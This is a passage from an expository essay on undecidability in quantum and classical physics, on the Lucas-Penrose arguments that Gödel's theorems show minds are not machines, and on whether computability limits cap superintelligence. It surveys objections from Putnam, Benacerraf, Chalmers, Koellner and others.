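The two results are compatible because a problem counts as decidable if a correct algorithm exists, even if nobody can identify it. ZFC proves that a suitable L(d) exists for Shiraishi's grid, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any particular number is large enough, just as it cannot prove the values of the larger Busy Beaver numbers. Shiraishi showed that L(d) grows at least as fast as those numbers, up to a fixed rescaling of d.

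### Finite samples, fine tuning and noise

All these results depend on something infinite, such as a grid of unlimited size, unlimited time or a wall with unlimited detail. A real crystal has a finite number of atoms, so a computer could in principle calculate its energy levels to any desired accuracy. A physicist can also measure whether it has a gap. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues therefore describe undecidability as a feature of the mathematical model, not of the physical system. However, measuring one sample does not show how a larger one would behave.

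The systems are also very unusual. Cubitt and colleagues called their own models "highly artificial" and did not know whether the result would still hold after small changes to the interactions. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) proved in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that it does not hold for the chains, because adding an arbitrarily small energy for each marker makes the problem decidable for the resulting family.

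In the original chains, each marker adds exactly 1/2 to the energy and each segment lowers it by slightly more than 1/2. The gap depends on halting only through this small difference, which is less than 1 divided by 2 to the power 2ʷ for a segment of w particles. If each marker adds an extra millionth, the increase outweighs the difference for every segment of five or more particles. A machine that needs a segment that long to halt then has the same effect on the gap as one that never halts, so a calculation on short chains is enough to determine whether there is a gap. Xu and colleagues report that their construction is equally fragile. It is unclear whether any small change would also make the gap decidable in the two-dimensional grids, because Robinson's tiling is much more rigid.

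Noise can also restore computability in moving systems. In 2012 Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas studied systems confined to a bounded region, as Moore's point is, and asked what fraction of the time such a system spends in each part of the region in the long run. For some simple systems, no algorithm can compute these fractions. But if a small random disturbance occurs at every step, an algorithm can compute them, even though any single path becomes harder to predict. With noise, the point's position is no longer precise enough to store a long tape.

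This remedy does not work for every system, because a computer with room for extra copies of its data can correct errors. Peter Gács designed an endless row of simple cells that computes reliably even though every cell makes occasional random mistakes. The effect of noise is still unknown for many quantum systems. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues list it as an open question whether any property of grids of particles remains undecidable above absolute zero.

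### Sudden changes at unpredictable sizes

Physicists cannot simulate every atom in a crystal, so they often simulate small samples of increasing size and extrapolate. Cubitt and colleagues point out that this method fails for their systems. A grid can look gapless at every size up to some threshold and have a gap of 1 beyond it. No algorithm can calculate an upper limit on the threshold from the interaction rule. If one could, we could simulate a grid of that size and find out whether the machine halts.

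*Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2015) gives explicit examples of such jumps. In one, each particle has six states and the ground state changes abruptly at a grid size of 15 × 15. With ten states per particle, the threshold can be as large as 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴. As the number of states increases, the threshold grows faster than any computable function.

A threshold of 15 is small enough to find by calculation or experiment, and one of 10³⁶⁵³⁴ is far beyond the size of any real sample. The practical risk comes from thresholds in between, where a sample fits in a laboratory but is too large to simulate. Extrapolation could then give the wrong answer about a real material. A finite calculation could find such a threshold in principle, so the obstacle would be the amount of computation. Nobody has shown that a natural material behaves this way.

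### A theory of everything and a simulated universe

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino argue that no purely algorithmic theory can account for all of physical reality. They describe a complete theory of quantum gravity as a formal theory, with axioms from which an algorithm would derive space, time and everything in them. By Gödel's theorem, such a theory leaves some true statements unproved. They conclude that science must supplement it with "non-algorithmic understanding", an idea they take from Roger Penrose. They also argue that the universe cannot be a simulation, because any simulation runs on an algorithm.

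The Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, is a counterexample to this reasoning. It is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The game is Turing complete, so no algorithm can tell, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever lead to the second. By Gödel's theorem, any sound formal theory also leaves some truths about the game unproved. Yet the two rules are a complete theory of the game's world, and any laptop can simulate it.

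A simulation only has to compute what happens next, not decide whether something will ever happen. To show that nobody could simulate the universe on a computer, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process whose individual steps no algorithm can compute, even approximately. Such a process would refute the physical Church–Turing thesis. Neither Gödel's theorem nor the undecidable systems of Moore and of Cubitt and colleagues provide one, since the behaviour of those systems is undecidable only in so far as they imitate ordinary computers. Even if our universe contained such a process, the argument would rule out only simulators whose computers can do no more than Turing machines.

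David Wolpert has reached nearly the opposite conclusion about simulation. Using Stephen Kleene's theorem about programs that can refer to their own text, he proved that a universe with computable laws could, under certain assumptions, contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer itself.

Whether Gödel's theorem rules out a theory of everything depends on what the theory is expected to do. If it must answer every question about the consequences of its laws, the theorem does rule it out, but Moore's particle shows that Newtonian mechanics cannot do this either. Physicists looking for a theory of everything usually want the basic laws, and undecidability does not prevent anyone from finding them or writing them down.

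## Does Gödel's theorem show that a human mind is not a machine?

Faizal and colleagues' appeal to "non-algorithmic understanding" comes from an older claim that Gödel's theorem shows human minds can do something no computer can. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas defended this claim in a talk in 1959 and then in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). He argued against mechanism, the view that a mind works like a machine, by following definite rules. The paper provoked decades of replies and rejoinders, many of which the journal *Etica & Politica* reprinted in 2003.

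### Lucas's argument

Lucas considered machines that produce statements of arithmetic. Such a machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. One can write the operations down as rules of inference and the assumptions as axioms, so the machine's output consists of the theorems of a formal theory. Lucas even allowed the machine to make random choices, as long as it chose among permitted steps. His argument then runs:

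- Suppose that a machine M produces exactly the arithmetical statements that Lucas can see to be true.
- These statements are the theorems of a formal theory T, which includes basic arithmetic.
- T is consistent.
- Lucas can follow Gödel's proof and see that T's Gödel sentence, G, is true.
- T does not prove G, so M never produces it.
- Lucas can therefore see the truth of a statement that M never produces, which contradicts the supposition.

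Since M could be any machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is an adequate model of his mind. Adding G to M's axioms makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, and the argument applies again.

Lucas argued only that each machine differs from him on at least one statement, not that minds are better than machines. He granted that machines might outdo people in almost every other respect. He was comparing what he and the machine could do with unlimited time. Everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so a machine could store it and play it back.

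### The missing premise

Gödel's proof shows only that *if T is consistent*, G is true. T proves this conditional statement too, so M can also produce it. Lucas has an advantage over M only if he also knows that T is consistent.

People do have good grounds for thinking that some theories are consistent. Lucas cited Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent, but a machine that lists the theorems of ZFC also proves that PA is consistent. Gentzen's proof shows that mathematicians know things PA does not prove, but knowing them does not require being more than a machine.

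Lucas's argument requires T to prove every arithmetical truth that he could ever come to see. If some consistent theory does that, then by Gödel's second theorem he cannot see that the theory is consistent. If he assumes that he can, he is assuming that no such theory exists, which is what he set out to prove.

People can also easily be wrong about whether a theory is consistent. Gottlob Frege's axioms for set theory seemed sound until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, which is therefore false. Anyone who had applied Lucas's method to Frege's system before Russell's discovery would have asserted that false sentence. For other theories, the question stays open for decades. W. V. Quine proposed the set theory New Foundations in 1937, and Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked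 proof of its consistency only in 2024.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection when Lucas first described the argument to him. He later put it as a point of logic. Lucas can see that if T is consistent, then G is true, but it does not follow that if T is consistent, Lucas can see that G is true. Similarly, someone who has bet on heads knows that if the coin landed heads, they won, but while the coin is still covered, they don't know that they won, even if it did land heads.

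### Asking the mechanist

Lucas replied in *Satan stultified* (1968) that his opponent supplies the missing premise. Suppose a mechanist says that Lucas is the machine M. Lucas asks whether M can prove its own Gödel sentence, G. If the mechanist says yes, T is inconsistent and M would assert every sentence, which Lucas does not do. If the mechanist says no, there is a sentence that T does not prove, so T is consistent and G is true. Lucas can then assert G, which M cannot do.

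But the mechanist may not know whether T is consistent, even after studying Lucas's brain in great detail and concluding that M matches him. Lucas thought that such a mechanist had not done the necessary work. However, a claim can be true even if the person who makes it cannot answer every question about it.

The exchange also gives Lucas information that M did not have, as the philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979. Lewis distinguished what Lucas would ordinarily assert from what he would assert when accused of being a particular machine. A fair comparison has to make the same distinction for the machine. If M can accept new premises and someone adds the premise that T is consistent, M can derive G just as Lucas does.

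### A program its owner cannot vouch for

In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967), the philosopher Paul Benacerraf rebuilt Lucas's argument to find out what Gödel's theorems do imply about minds. He let "prove" cover informal proofs as well as formal ones, but only proofs of true statements. He then showed that no machine can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- the machine proves everything that follows from what Lucas can prove;
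- Lucas can prove that the machine's theorems include basic arithmetic;
- Lucas can prove that everything the machine proves follows from what he can prove.

Suppose a machine did satisfy these conditions. Lucas proves only truths, so he could prove that the machine is consistent. The machine would then prove its own consistency too, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. But everything it proves follows from truths, so it cannot be inconsistent.

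Lucas denies that any machine can prove everything he can. Benacerraf observed that one can equally well deny that Lucas can prove the right things about the machine. Lucas may be a machine whose program is too complicated for him to discover. Even if he had a printout of his program, he could not prove both that it includes basic arithmetic and that he can establish everything it proves. Gödel had reached a related either-or conclusion in 1951, and Penrose later tried to rule out the possibility that Benacerraf left open.

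Lucas answered that other mathematicians, or computers, could help him work out the Gödel sentence of a very complicated machine. This help would not be enough, because the hard part is knowing whether the theory is consistent. Writing down the sentence is routine once one has the program.

He also called Benacerraf's position empty, because it does not specify which machine he is, and incoherent, because he has an argument against each particular machine. But he has such an argument only for machines that he knows to be consistent, and it is coherent to say that something exists without being able to identify it. For example, ZFC proves that BB(215) has a value, but if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove what the value is. The position also has content, since it would be false if human reasoning depended on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

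### Are people consistent?

Putnam also suggested that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so Lucas could not name one that such a machine fails to produce.

Lucas admitted that people contradict themselves, but wrote that these contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. When people notice a contradiction, they withdraw one of the two statements. He argued that a truly inconsistent machine would keep both statements and assert everything else as well.

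He considered a machine that hides its contradictions, for instance by rejecting the longer of any two proofs whose conclusions conflict. He thought it would be a poor model of a mind, because a reasonable person who finds that a rule leads to contradictions gives it up or corrects it, rather than continuing to use it whenever it is convenient.

But a machine with contradictory assumptions has to derive the contradiction before it can assert everything, and that derivation could take longer than a human life. In a 1990 talk, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas conceded that against this possibility "the Gödelian argument can avail us nothing". He argued instead that mechanists who accept it undermine their own case, because they rely on rational argument while holding that reason is inconsistent. But inconsistency need not undermine rational argument. The contradiction in Frege's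 set theory did not make ordinary arithmetic unreliable, and people can reason well about most things even if some of their beliefs conflict.

Lucas called confidence in one's own consistency "an act of faith", without which thinking would be impossible. Anthony Hutton objected in *This Gödel is killing me* (1976) that such confidence cannot respond to evidence. If someone gives their own consistency a probability of 1, the rules of probability keep it at 1 whatever they learn. Lucas replied that people can know something while admitting that they might be wrong. That is a sensible account of knowledge, but it weakens his argument because it makes his assertion of G a well-supported belief instead of a certainty. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from reporting that its own theory is probably consistent.

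### Whiteley's sentence

C. H. Whiteley described Lucas's argument as "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" in a 1962 reply also called *Minds, Machines and Godel*. His counterexample, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula."

If Lucas asserts this sentence, he contradicts himself. So if he is consistent, he does not assert it, and it is true. Everyone else can assert it without contradiction. Whiteley can therefore assert a truth that Lucas cannot, but nobody would conclude that they have different kinds of mind.

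Lucas responded to objections of this sort in a 1996 talk, *The Gödelian Argument*. He said he had never denied that minds have limits, and had claimed only that a mind differs from each particular machine. But Whiteley's sentence raises a doubt about what that difference shows, because a sentence that mentions one reasoner can defeat that reasoner and no other, whether or not it is a machine.

The comparison is imperfect, because Whiteley's sentence depends on what it means for a person to assert something consistently, which is vague. A Gödel sentence for Lucas would be a precise statement of arithmetic, but nobody could write one down without a formal theory that describes him.

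### Repeating the step through the ordinals

A programmer can make a machine take Lucas's step. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, let T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. Each new axiom lets the theory prove the previous theory's Gödel sentence. A program can list all these axioms, so together they form a single formal theory, T_ω. This theory has a Gödel sentence too. Adding the axiom that T_ω is consistent gives T_(ω+1), and the process continues through the larger ordinals.

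The mathematician I. J. Good argued that one could presumably program a second machine to use whatever method a person uses to improve on the first. Lucas answered in *Human and Machine Logic* that the second machine is irrelevant, because the mechanist had claimed to be the first. If the mechanist now claims to be the second, he can improve on that one too.

At the infinite stages, however, it is not always clear whether the next step is safe. To add the axiom that all the theories so far are jointly consistent, one needs a program that lists them. Such a program serves as a *notation* for the ordinal the process has reached. Turing studied these sequences in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962. Some programs only look like notations. Take any program p, and consider:

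```
define theory(n):
    run p for n steps
    if p has stopped, return PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1
    otherwise, return Tₙ
```

If p runs forever, this program lists T₀, T₁, T₂, … and is a valid notation for ω. If p halts, the list includes an inconsistent theory. The axiom "all the listed theories are jointly consistent" therefore implies that p never halts. Turing used a subtler version of this argument to show that every true statement that a program never halts has a proof just after the first infinite stage.

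This does not give a way to discover which programs never halt. The new axiom is safe only if the program is a notation for ω, and one can know that only by already knowing that p runs for ever. An algorithm that recognised every valid notation would solve the halting problem.

Lucas agreed in 1996 that no algorithm can name all the ordinals. He said that when people run out of names, they invent new ones, "not according to some rule but by the exercise of ingenuity". He also argued that any difficulty about notations is a problem for the mechanist, who has to specify the machine, while the mind only has to take the next step. But the next step is only as reliable as the notation it starts from. Mathematicians have invented notations for some very large ordinals, but Lucas gave no reason to think they could keep recognising valid notations without limit.

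David Lewis had made a similar point in *Lucas against Mechanism* (1969). He interpreted Lucas as defending a rule of inference that takes any set of statements a machine lists and concludes that the set is consistent. The rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, because a set of true statements is always consistent. Lewis called everything that follows from the axioms of PA by ordinary logic and this rule "Lucas arithmetic". If those axioms are true, no machine can list exactly the theorems of Lucas arithmetic, because the rule would supply the statement that the machine's output is consistent.

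So if Lucas could recognise every theorem of Lucas arithmetic, he would not be a machine. But some of its proofs are infinitely long, and no mechanical procedure can check even all the finite ones. Checking a use of the rule requires determining whether a given set of statements is exactly what a given machine lists, and a general method for that would solve the halting problem. Lewis saw no reason to think that Lucas could recognise every theorem.

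In a rejoinder with the same title, Lucas said that he didn't need the whole of Lucas arithmetic, and that one theorem for each machine is enough, if he can recognise it and the machine cannot prove it. If the axioms of PA are true, every consistent machine misses some theorem of Lucas arithmetic. But it does not follow that for every machine, Lucas can recognise a theorem that it misses. If he is a machine himself, he cannot recognise any of the theorems that his own program misses.

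### Machines that make mistakes

Turing considered this use of the theorems well before Lucas did. In a February 1947 lecture, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that if a machine "is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." The theorems show that a machine that never gives a wrong answer must sometimes give no answer, but they do not limit what a machine can achieve if it is allowed to make mistakes.

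In 1950 Turing returned to the subject under the name "the mathematical objection". He noted that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. He added that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior when a machine does.

The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a fallible machine that adopts plausible but unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as extra axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas correctly noted that it might adopt the *negation* of a Gödel sentence, which is false but never leads to a contradiction. He also claimed that a machine that corrects its own mistakes is still subject to Gödel's theorem, because it must revise its axioms according to rules.

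But Gödel's theorem applies only to a consistent set of statements that a program can list. A program can list everything Rogers's machine asserts, but this includes its mistakes, so the list may be inconsistent. The statements it asserts and never withdraws may be consistent, but in general no program can list them, because a program that simulates the machine cannot always determine which assertions are final.

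The simple guesser described earlier answers "runs for ever" until it sees a program stop. A Gödel sentence amounts to a claim that some program never halts, so the guesser can assert one as soon as someone gives it the theory. If the theory is consistent, the guesser never has to withdraw the assertion, so it passes Lucas's test against every consistent theory without understanding any of them. It also asserts the Gödel sentences of inconsistent theories until a contradiction turns up, as Lucas would have done with Frege's theory.

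Machines that revise their answers still have limits. For any such machine, Gödel's method yields an arithmetical sentence D that is true exactly when the machine never settles on D, meaning that it never asserts D for good. The machine therefore either settles on a falsehood or fails to settle on a truth. A person could conclude that D is true only by knowing that the machine never settles on a false statement, which is even harder to establish than consistency.

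McCarthy (2018), in *Normativity and mechanism*, argues that machines of this kind have another limit. If an algorithm governs the machine's revisions and those revisions meet a certain standard of rational coherence, the machine cannot make some very elementary inferences from examples to a general rule. Whether this distinguishes machines from people depends on whether people can make all those inferences and still meet the same standard.

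## Does Penrose's later argument succeed, and what did Gödel conclude?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and added a new one in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In both books he concludes that human mathematical understanding involves something no computer can do. Gödel had considered the same question in 1951 and claimed to have proved less.

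### One algorithm for all mathematicians

Penrose's 1989 argument concerns mathematicians as a group. He reasoned that a correct proof that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully understands it. So if mathematicians judge proofs by algorithms, those algorithms must all amount to a single formal theory. If mathematicians could know that this theory was sound, they would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, although the theory does not prove it. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they could know to be sound.

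Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, objects that mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid. For most of history, nearly all rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a completed whole, but most now accept them.

Even without that objection, the conclusion leaves open Benacerraf's possibility that people follow a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose (1996) called this far-fetched because the algorithm would have to settle some questions that standard set theory does not, and settling them would not have helped our ancestors survive. But evolution could have produced a general ability to reason that people later applied to set theory, and this account allows that ability to be computable.

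Penrose also argued that we would recognise the algorithm as sound, because its axioms would seem true to us and we would not rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, replied that a simulation of a brain need not look like a list of axioms and rules. One can convert it into a theory with the same output, but the rules of that theory might be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid.

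More generally, an argument assumes its conclusion if it begins by granting people the ability to tell whether any given theory is consistent. A reasoner with this ability could also tell whether any given program runs forever, which no machine can do. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers the theory formed by adding the Riemann hypothesis to PA as an axiom. This theory is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true, so nobody could know that it was consistent without settling the hypothesis, which was still open when Koellner wrote.

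### The argument of 1994

Penrose's later argument does not require anyone to examine a theory and see that it is consistent. He presented it as a dialogue between a robot mathematician and its designer, late in a long chapter, and most reviewers overlooked it.

Let F be a formal theory, and let "I am F" mean that F proves exactly what human mathematicians could in principle prove. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom, and let G′ be the Gödel sentence of F′. The version that Penrose gave in 1996 then runs as follows:

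1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Everything I can prove is true, so F is sound.
3. "I am F" is true by supposition, so F′ is sound as well.
4. Therefore G′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. This reasoning proves the statement "if I am F, then G′ is true", so that statement is among the things I can prove.
6. Since I am F, F proves it too.
7. F′ also has the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves G′, which contradicts step 4.

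Since F could be any formal theory, Penrose concluded that no machine captures everything that mathematicians can prove.

Lucas had to know that the theory was consistent. In Penrose's later argument, that knowledge follows from the supposition "I am F", because anyone who trusts their own proofs and is F must also trust F's proofs. The argument would also rule out a program that nobody could ever identify. Chalmers's summary starts from the supposition that I *know* I am F, which would show only that nobody can discover their own program, but Penrose pointed out that he needed only the supposition that I am F.

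The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, corrected several technical errors in the book. Penrose sometimes called a theory sound if all its theorems were true, and sometimes as long as its never-halts theorems were true, which amounts to consistency. He also wrote that a consistent theory always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. A counterexample is the "self-hating" theory described earlier, PA with the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Adding the statement that this theory is consistent creates a contradiction, because that statement implies that PA is consistent.

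Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined the argument. The counterexample does not affect the steps above, because they concern a sound theory.

Feferman himself thought it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer. He observed that mathematicians find proofs through insight and educated guesses, not by going through all possible proofs in order. But he thought Gödel's theorem added nothing to this case. The observation doesn't separate people from machines either, since a computer can also search for proofs without going through them in order.

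### Can a reasoner be certain that it is sound?

The argument relies on the claim that everything I can prove is true, and I must be certain of this claim for the reasoning to count as a proof. Chalmers, using an argument suggested by Daryl McCullough, showed that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if the reasoner is not a machine. Suppose a reasoner knows basic arithmetic and satisfies these conditions:

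- if it can establish a statement, it can also establish that it believes the statement, and it knows this about itself;
- it knows that it believes whatever follows directly from its other beliefs;
- it is certain that it does not believe a contradiction.

Gödel's method gives a sentence N that is equivalent to "I do not believe N". The reasoner can work out that if it believed N, it would believe both that it believed N and that it did not. It is certain that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe N. But this conclusion is equivalent to N, so it now believes N and has contradicted itself.

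This derivation does not assume that the reasoner follows an algorithm. Penrose combined "I am F" with certainty about his own soundness, reached a contradiction, and rejected "I am F". Chalmers instead rejects the certainty, because it leads to a contradiction even without "I am F". People may be sound, he writes, but they cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose replied that mathematicians obviously trust their own methods of proof, and that this is harmless if one restricts the statements in question. He imagined a being that asserts every true never-halts statement and nothing else. It can privately reflect that all its assertions are true. The sentence N would cause no trouble. No program can list the being's assertions, so "I do not assert N" is not a never-halts statement and the being never has to assert it.

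This reply works against Chalmers's contradiction, but the same restriction also blocks Penrose's argument. The statement "if I am F, then G′ is true" refers to everything I can prove, so it is not a never-halts statement. If F has to match me only on never-halts statements, there is no reason to think that F proves this one, so F′ need not prove G′. Stern points out in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that the argument already fails when restricted to statements of arithmetic. Penrose needs statements about what he himself can prove to reach the contradiction, but trusting oneself on those statements is paradoxical.

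### Koellner's analysis

Philosophers call a statement *absolutely provable* if the human mind could in principle prove it by any means, not just from one set of axioms. Penrose's argument uses two principles about this notion:

- whatever is absolutely provable is true;
- whatever one has proved, including a statement about absolute provability, is absolutely provable.

John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that any theory that includes basic arithmetic and both principles is inconsistent, even though both seem harmless. The contradiction resembles the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Logicians often avoid that paradox by using a notion of truth that does not apply to sentences about truth. A similar restriction on provability would defeat Penrose's argument, because he has to prove statements about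 what he can prove.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, therefore looked for a consistent system in which truth and absolute provability can apply to sentences that mention truth and absolute provability. His system, DTK, extends a theory of truth by Feferman. Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, explain that DTK distinguishes *determinate* sentences, which can be true or false, from indeterminate ones like the liar. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate. One may conclude that a sentence proved in DTK is absolutely provable only if DTK also proves that the sentence is determinate. The rule for concluding that a sentence is true has a similar restriction.

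In DTK, "I am F" is indeterminate if it covers sentences about truth and provability as well as arithmetic. This blocks two steps of the argument. We cannot infer that F′ is sound from the truth of its extra axiom, or conclude that "if I am F, then G′ is true" is absolutely provable.

Koellner also proved that no other argument in DTK can show, for arithmetic, either that some machine matches the idealised human mind or that none does. Stronger principles about absolute provability do not change this, and he gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not help.

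Koellner discusses a simpler system, in which truth does not apply to sentences about truth. William Reinhardt proved that one can add to this system, without contradiction, the claim that the idealised mind is a machine. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved that one can even add the claim that the mind *knows* it is some machine. In this system, Gödel's theorem rules out only the stronger claim that there is a particular machine that the mind knows itself to be. Similarly, someone can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets has won without knowing which one.

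Corradini and Galvan derive a result from DTK that is more favourable to Penrose. They prove that if a machine matches the mind on all of arithmetic, there is a determinate sentence outside arithmetic that the mind can know and the machine cannot prove. So no machine matches the mind on everything. But their result leaves open the possibility that a machine can prove arithmetical truths that people cannot, and it does not settle Gödel's question about arithmetic.

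### Gödel's disjunction

In his 1951 Gibbs Lecture, Gödel argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or some questions about whole-number solutions of equations are *absolutely undecidable*, meaning that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that the human mind can prove, and that the mind proves only truths. The machine's theory is then sound, so its Gödel sentence is true and the theory does not prove it. The mind cannot prove the sentence either, because the mind and the machine prove the same statements. The mind also cannot prove the sentence's negation, which is false. The sentence is therefore absolutely undecidable.

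Absolute undecidability is much stronger than independence from PA or ZFC. Gödel pointed out that people can settle the Gödel sentence of PA by moving to a stronger theory, such as one that adds axioms about sets of whole numbers, and can then repeat the step. An absolutely undecidable sentence would remain undecided however far people could justifiably extend their theories.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical question is absolutely undecidable, but he did not claim to have proved this. According to the logician Hao Wang, who recorded their conversations, he thought that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could never answer. This expresses confidence in reason but gives no method for answering the questions. Gödel also told Wang that solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves would lead to a clear proof that the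 mind is not a machine. DTK avoids those paradoxes but does not provide that proof.

Gödel also thought that each half of the disjunction counted against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, it must be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. Penrose avoids this conclusion by denying that a computer could simulate everything the brain does. Gödel also argued that if some questions are absolutely undecidable, then mathematics is not a human invention, because a creator necessarily knows all the properties of what they create. But programmers often write programs without knowing whether they will halt.

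### The idealised mathematician

Real people die, forget things and make mistakes, so the disjunction is about an idealised mind. In Koellner's formal version, this mind knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Everything it can prove is true, and it knows what it can prove. Koellner grants these assumptions to give his opponents' arguments the best possible chance, but he doubts that the idealisation is justified.

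Penrose's idealisation is the standard mathematicians try to meet. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Drew McDermott cited this as evidence that mathematicians are not sound. Penrose replied that such errors can be corrected and that his argument concerns what people can in principle recognise as proved.

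The phrase "in principle" may not pick out one definite set of statements. With unlimited time and paper, mathematicians could check proofs of any length, but they would also have to decide which new axioms to accept. They already disagree about large cardinals, and accepting a large cardinal axiom means accepting new never-halts statements, such as that ZFC together with that axiom is consistent. Penrose acknowledged that beliefs about very large sets could affect such statements but did not think this mattered much for his argument. But anyone who imagines human mathematics extended indefinitely has to say how these disagreements would end, and the answer may affect whether a machine could produce the result.

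For this reason Avron denies that the disjunction is a mathematical fact. He argues that Gödel's theorem establishes that, for any definite set of arithmetical statements, either it is not the set of all truths or no formal theory has exactly those statements as its theorems. To get a claim about people, one must assume that "everything humans can prove" is such a set. Avron points out that the same reasoning would give an equally valid disjunction about "everything machines can prove". Stern also doubts that anyone can say anything interesting and coherent about absolute provability. If they are right, whether the idealised mind is a machine may have no definite answer until someone specifies the idealisation, and the specification may then settle it.

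### Quantum physics and consciousness

Penrose concludes from his arguments that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate. He finds no such processes in known physics, so he expects them in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with the physics of large objects. He suggests that these processes occur in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells, and that consciousness depends on them.

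This would not follow even if no machine could match the idealised mathematician. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, set aside whether the Gödelian argument works and questioned the step to physics. According to Penrose's reply, Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite amount of output, which some computer program could reproduce. Penrose answered that astronomers also have only finitely many observations of the planets, and that nobody thinks this prevents them from inferring laws of motion. That is a good answer if the computer merely plays back stored responses. But astronomers infer laws from what planets actually do, while Penrose relies on what mathematicians could do without limits or errors. He conceded that it might be "not unreasonable" to suppose that actual mathematicians are computational even if their ideal is not, though he found it hard to see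 how a computer could strive for such an ideal.

The proposed mechanism also has problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stanley Klein's objection that quantum effects would be hard to find in neural activity because the brain is warm and its proteins are floppy. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computation should.

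Penrose also wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently and intelligently as the one in his dialogue. Language models now converse that well, and AI systems have solved well-known open problems in mathematics. These developments make it harder to argue from what mathematicians actually achieve that their thinking depends on a physical process no computer can simulate. They do not refute the Gödelian argument, which concerns what people could prove in principle.

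## Do the theorems put a ceiling on how capable a mind can become?

Lucas and Penrose used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines cannot match human minds. A more popular argument uses Turing's theorem to conclude that AI can never become superintelligent. The Ukrainian technology site InternetUA published a version in September 2026, titled *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"). The article argues that any artificial general intelligence would be a computing system, and that no computing system can solve the halting problem, even with faster processors or more data. It concludes that an all-powerful digital mind is impossible, and that this refutes the idea of a "technological singularity" in which self-improving machines end up solving every problem.

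People who try to build or forecast a superintelligence rarely define it as a mind that can answer every question. The theorems would rule out a superintelligence defined that way.

### A limit that every reasoner shares

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence by comparison with people. Its example is a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Those experts cannot solve the halting problem either, unless human brains do something no computer can simulate. A machine could therefore pass this test without solving the halting problem.

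A limit on all reasoners does not show how close any of them is to it. No vehicle can travel faster than light, but aircraft are much faster than bicycles. Genewein and colleagues include Gödel's theorem and the halting problem in their list of limits on superintelligence, alongside the speed of light and the energy cost of computing. They point out that it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing.

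There is no best possible halting tester. If a tester never gives a false answer, we can improve it by adding the right answer for its own `contrary` program.

In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye applies Rice's theorem and several other results to all possible minds, but grants that there is "a great deal of room above us". Raye also infers from Rice's theorem that one superintelligence can understand another only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running it. The theorem does not imply this, because it rules out only a method that works on every program. For example, abstract interpretation can take only a handful of steps to find the final value of a loop that counts to a billion.

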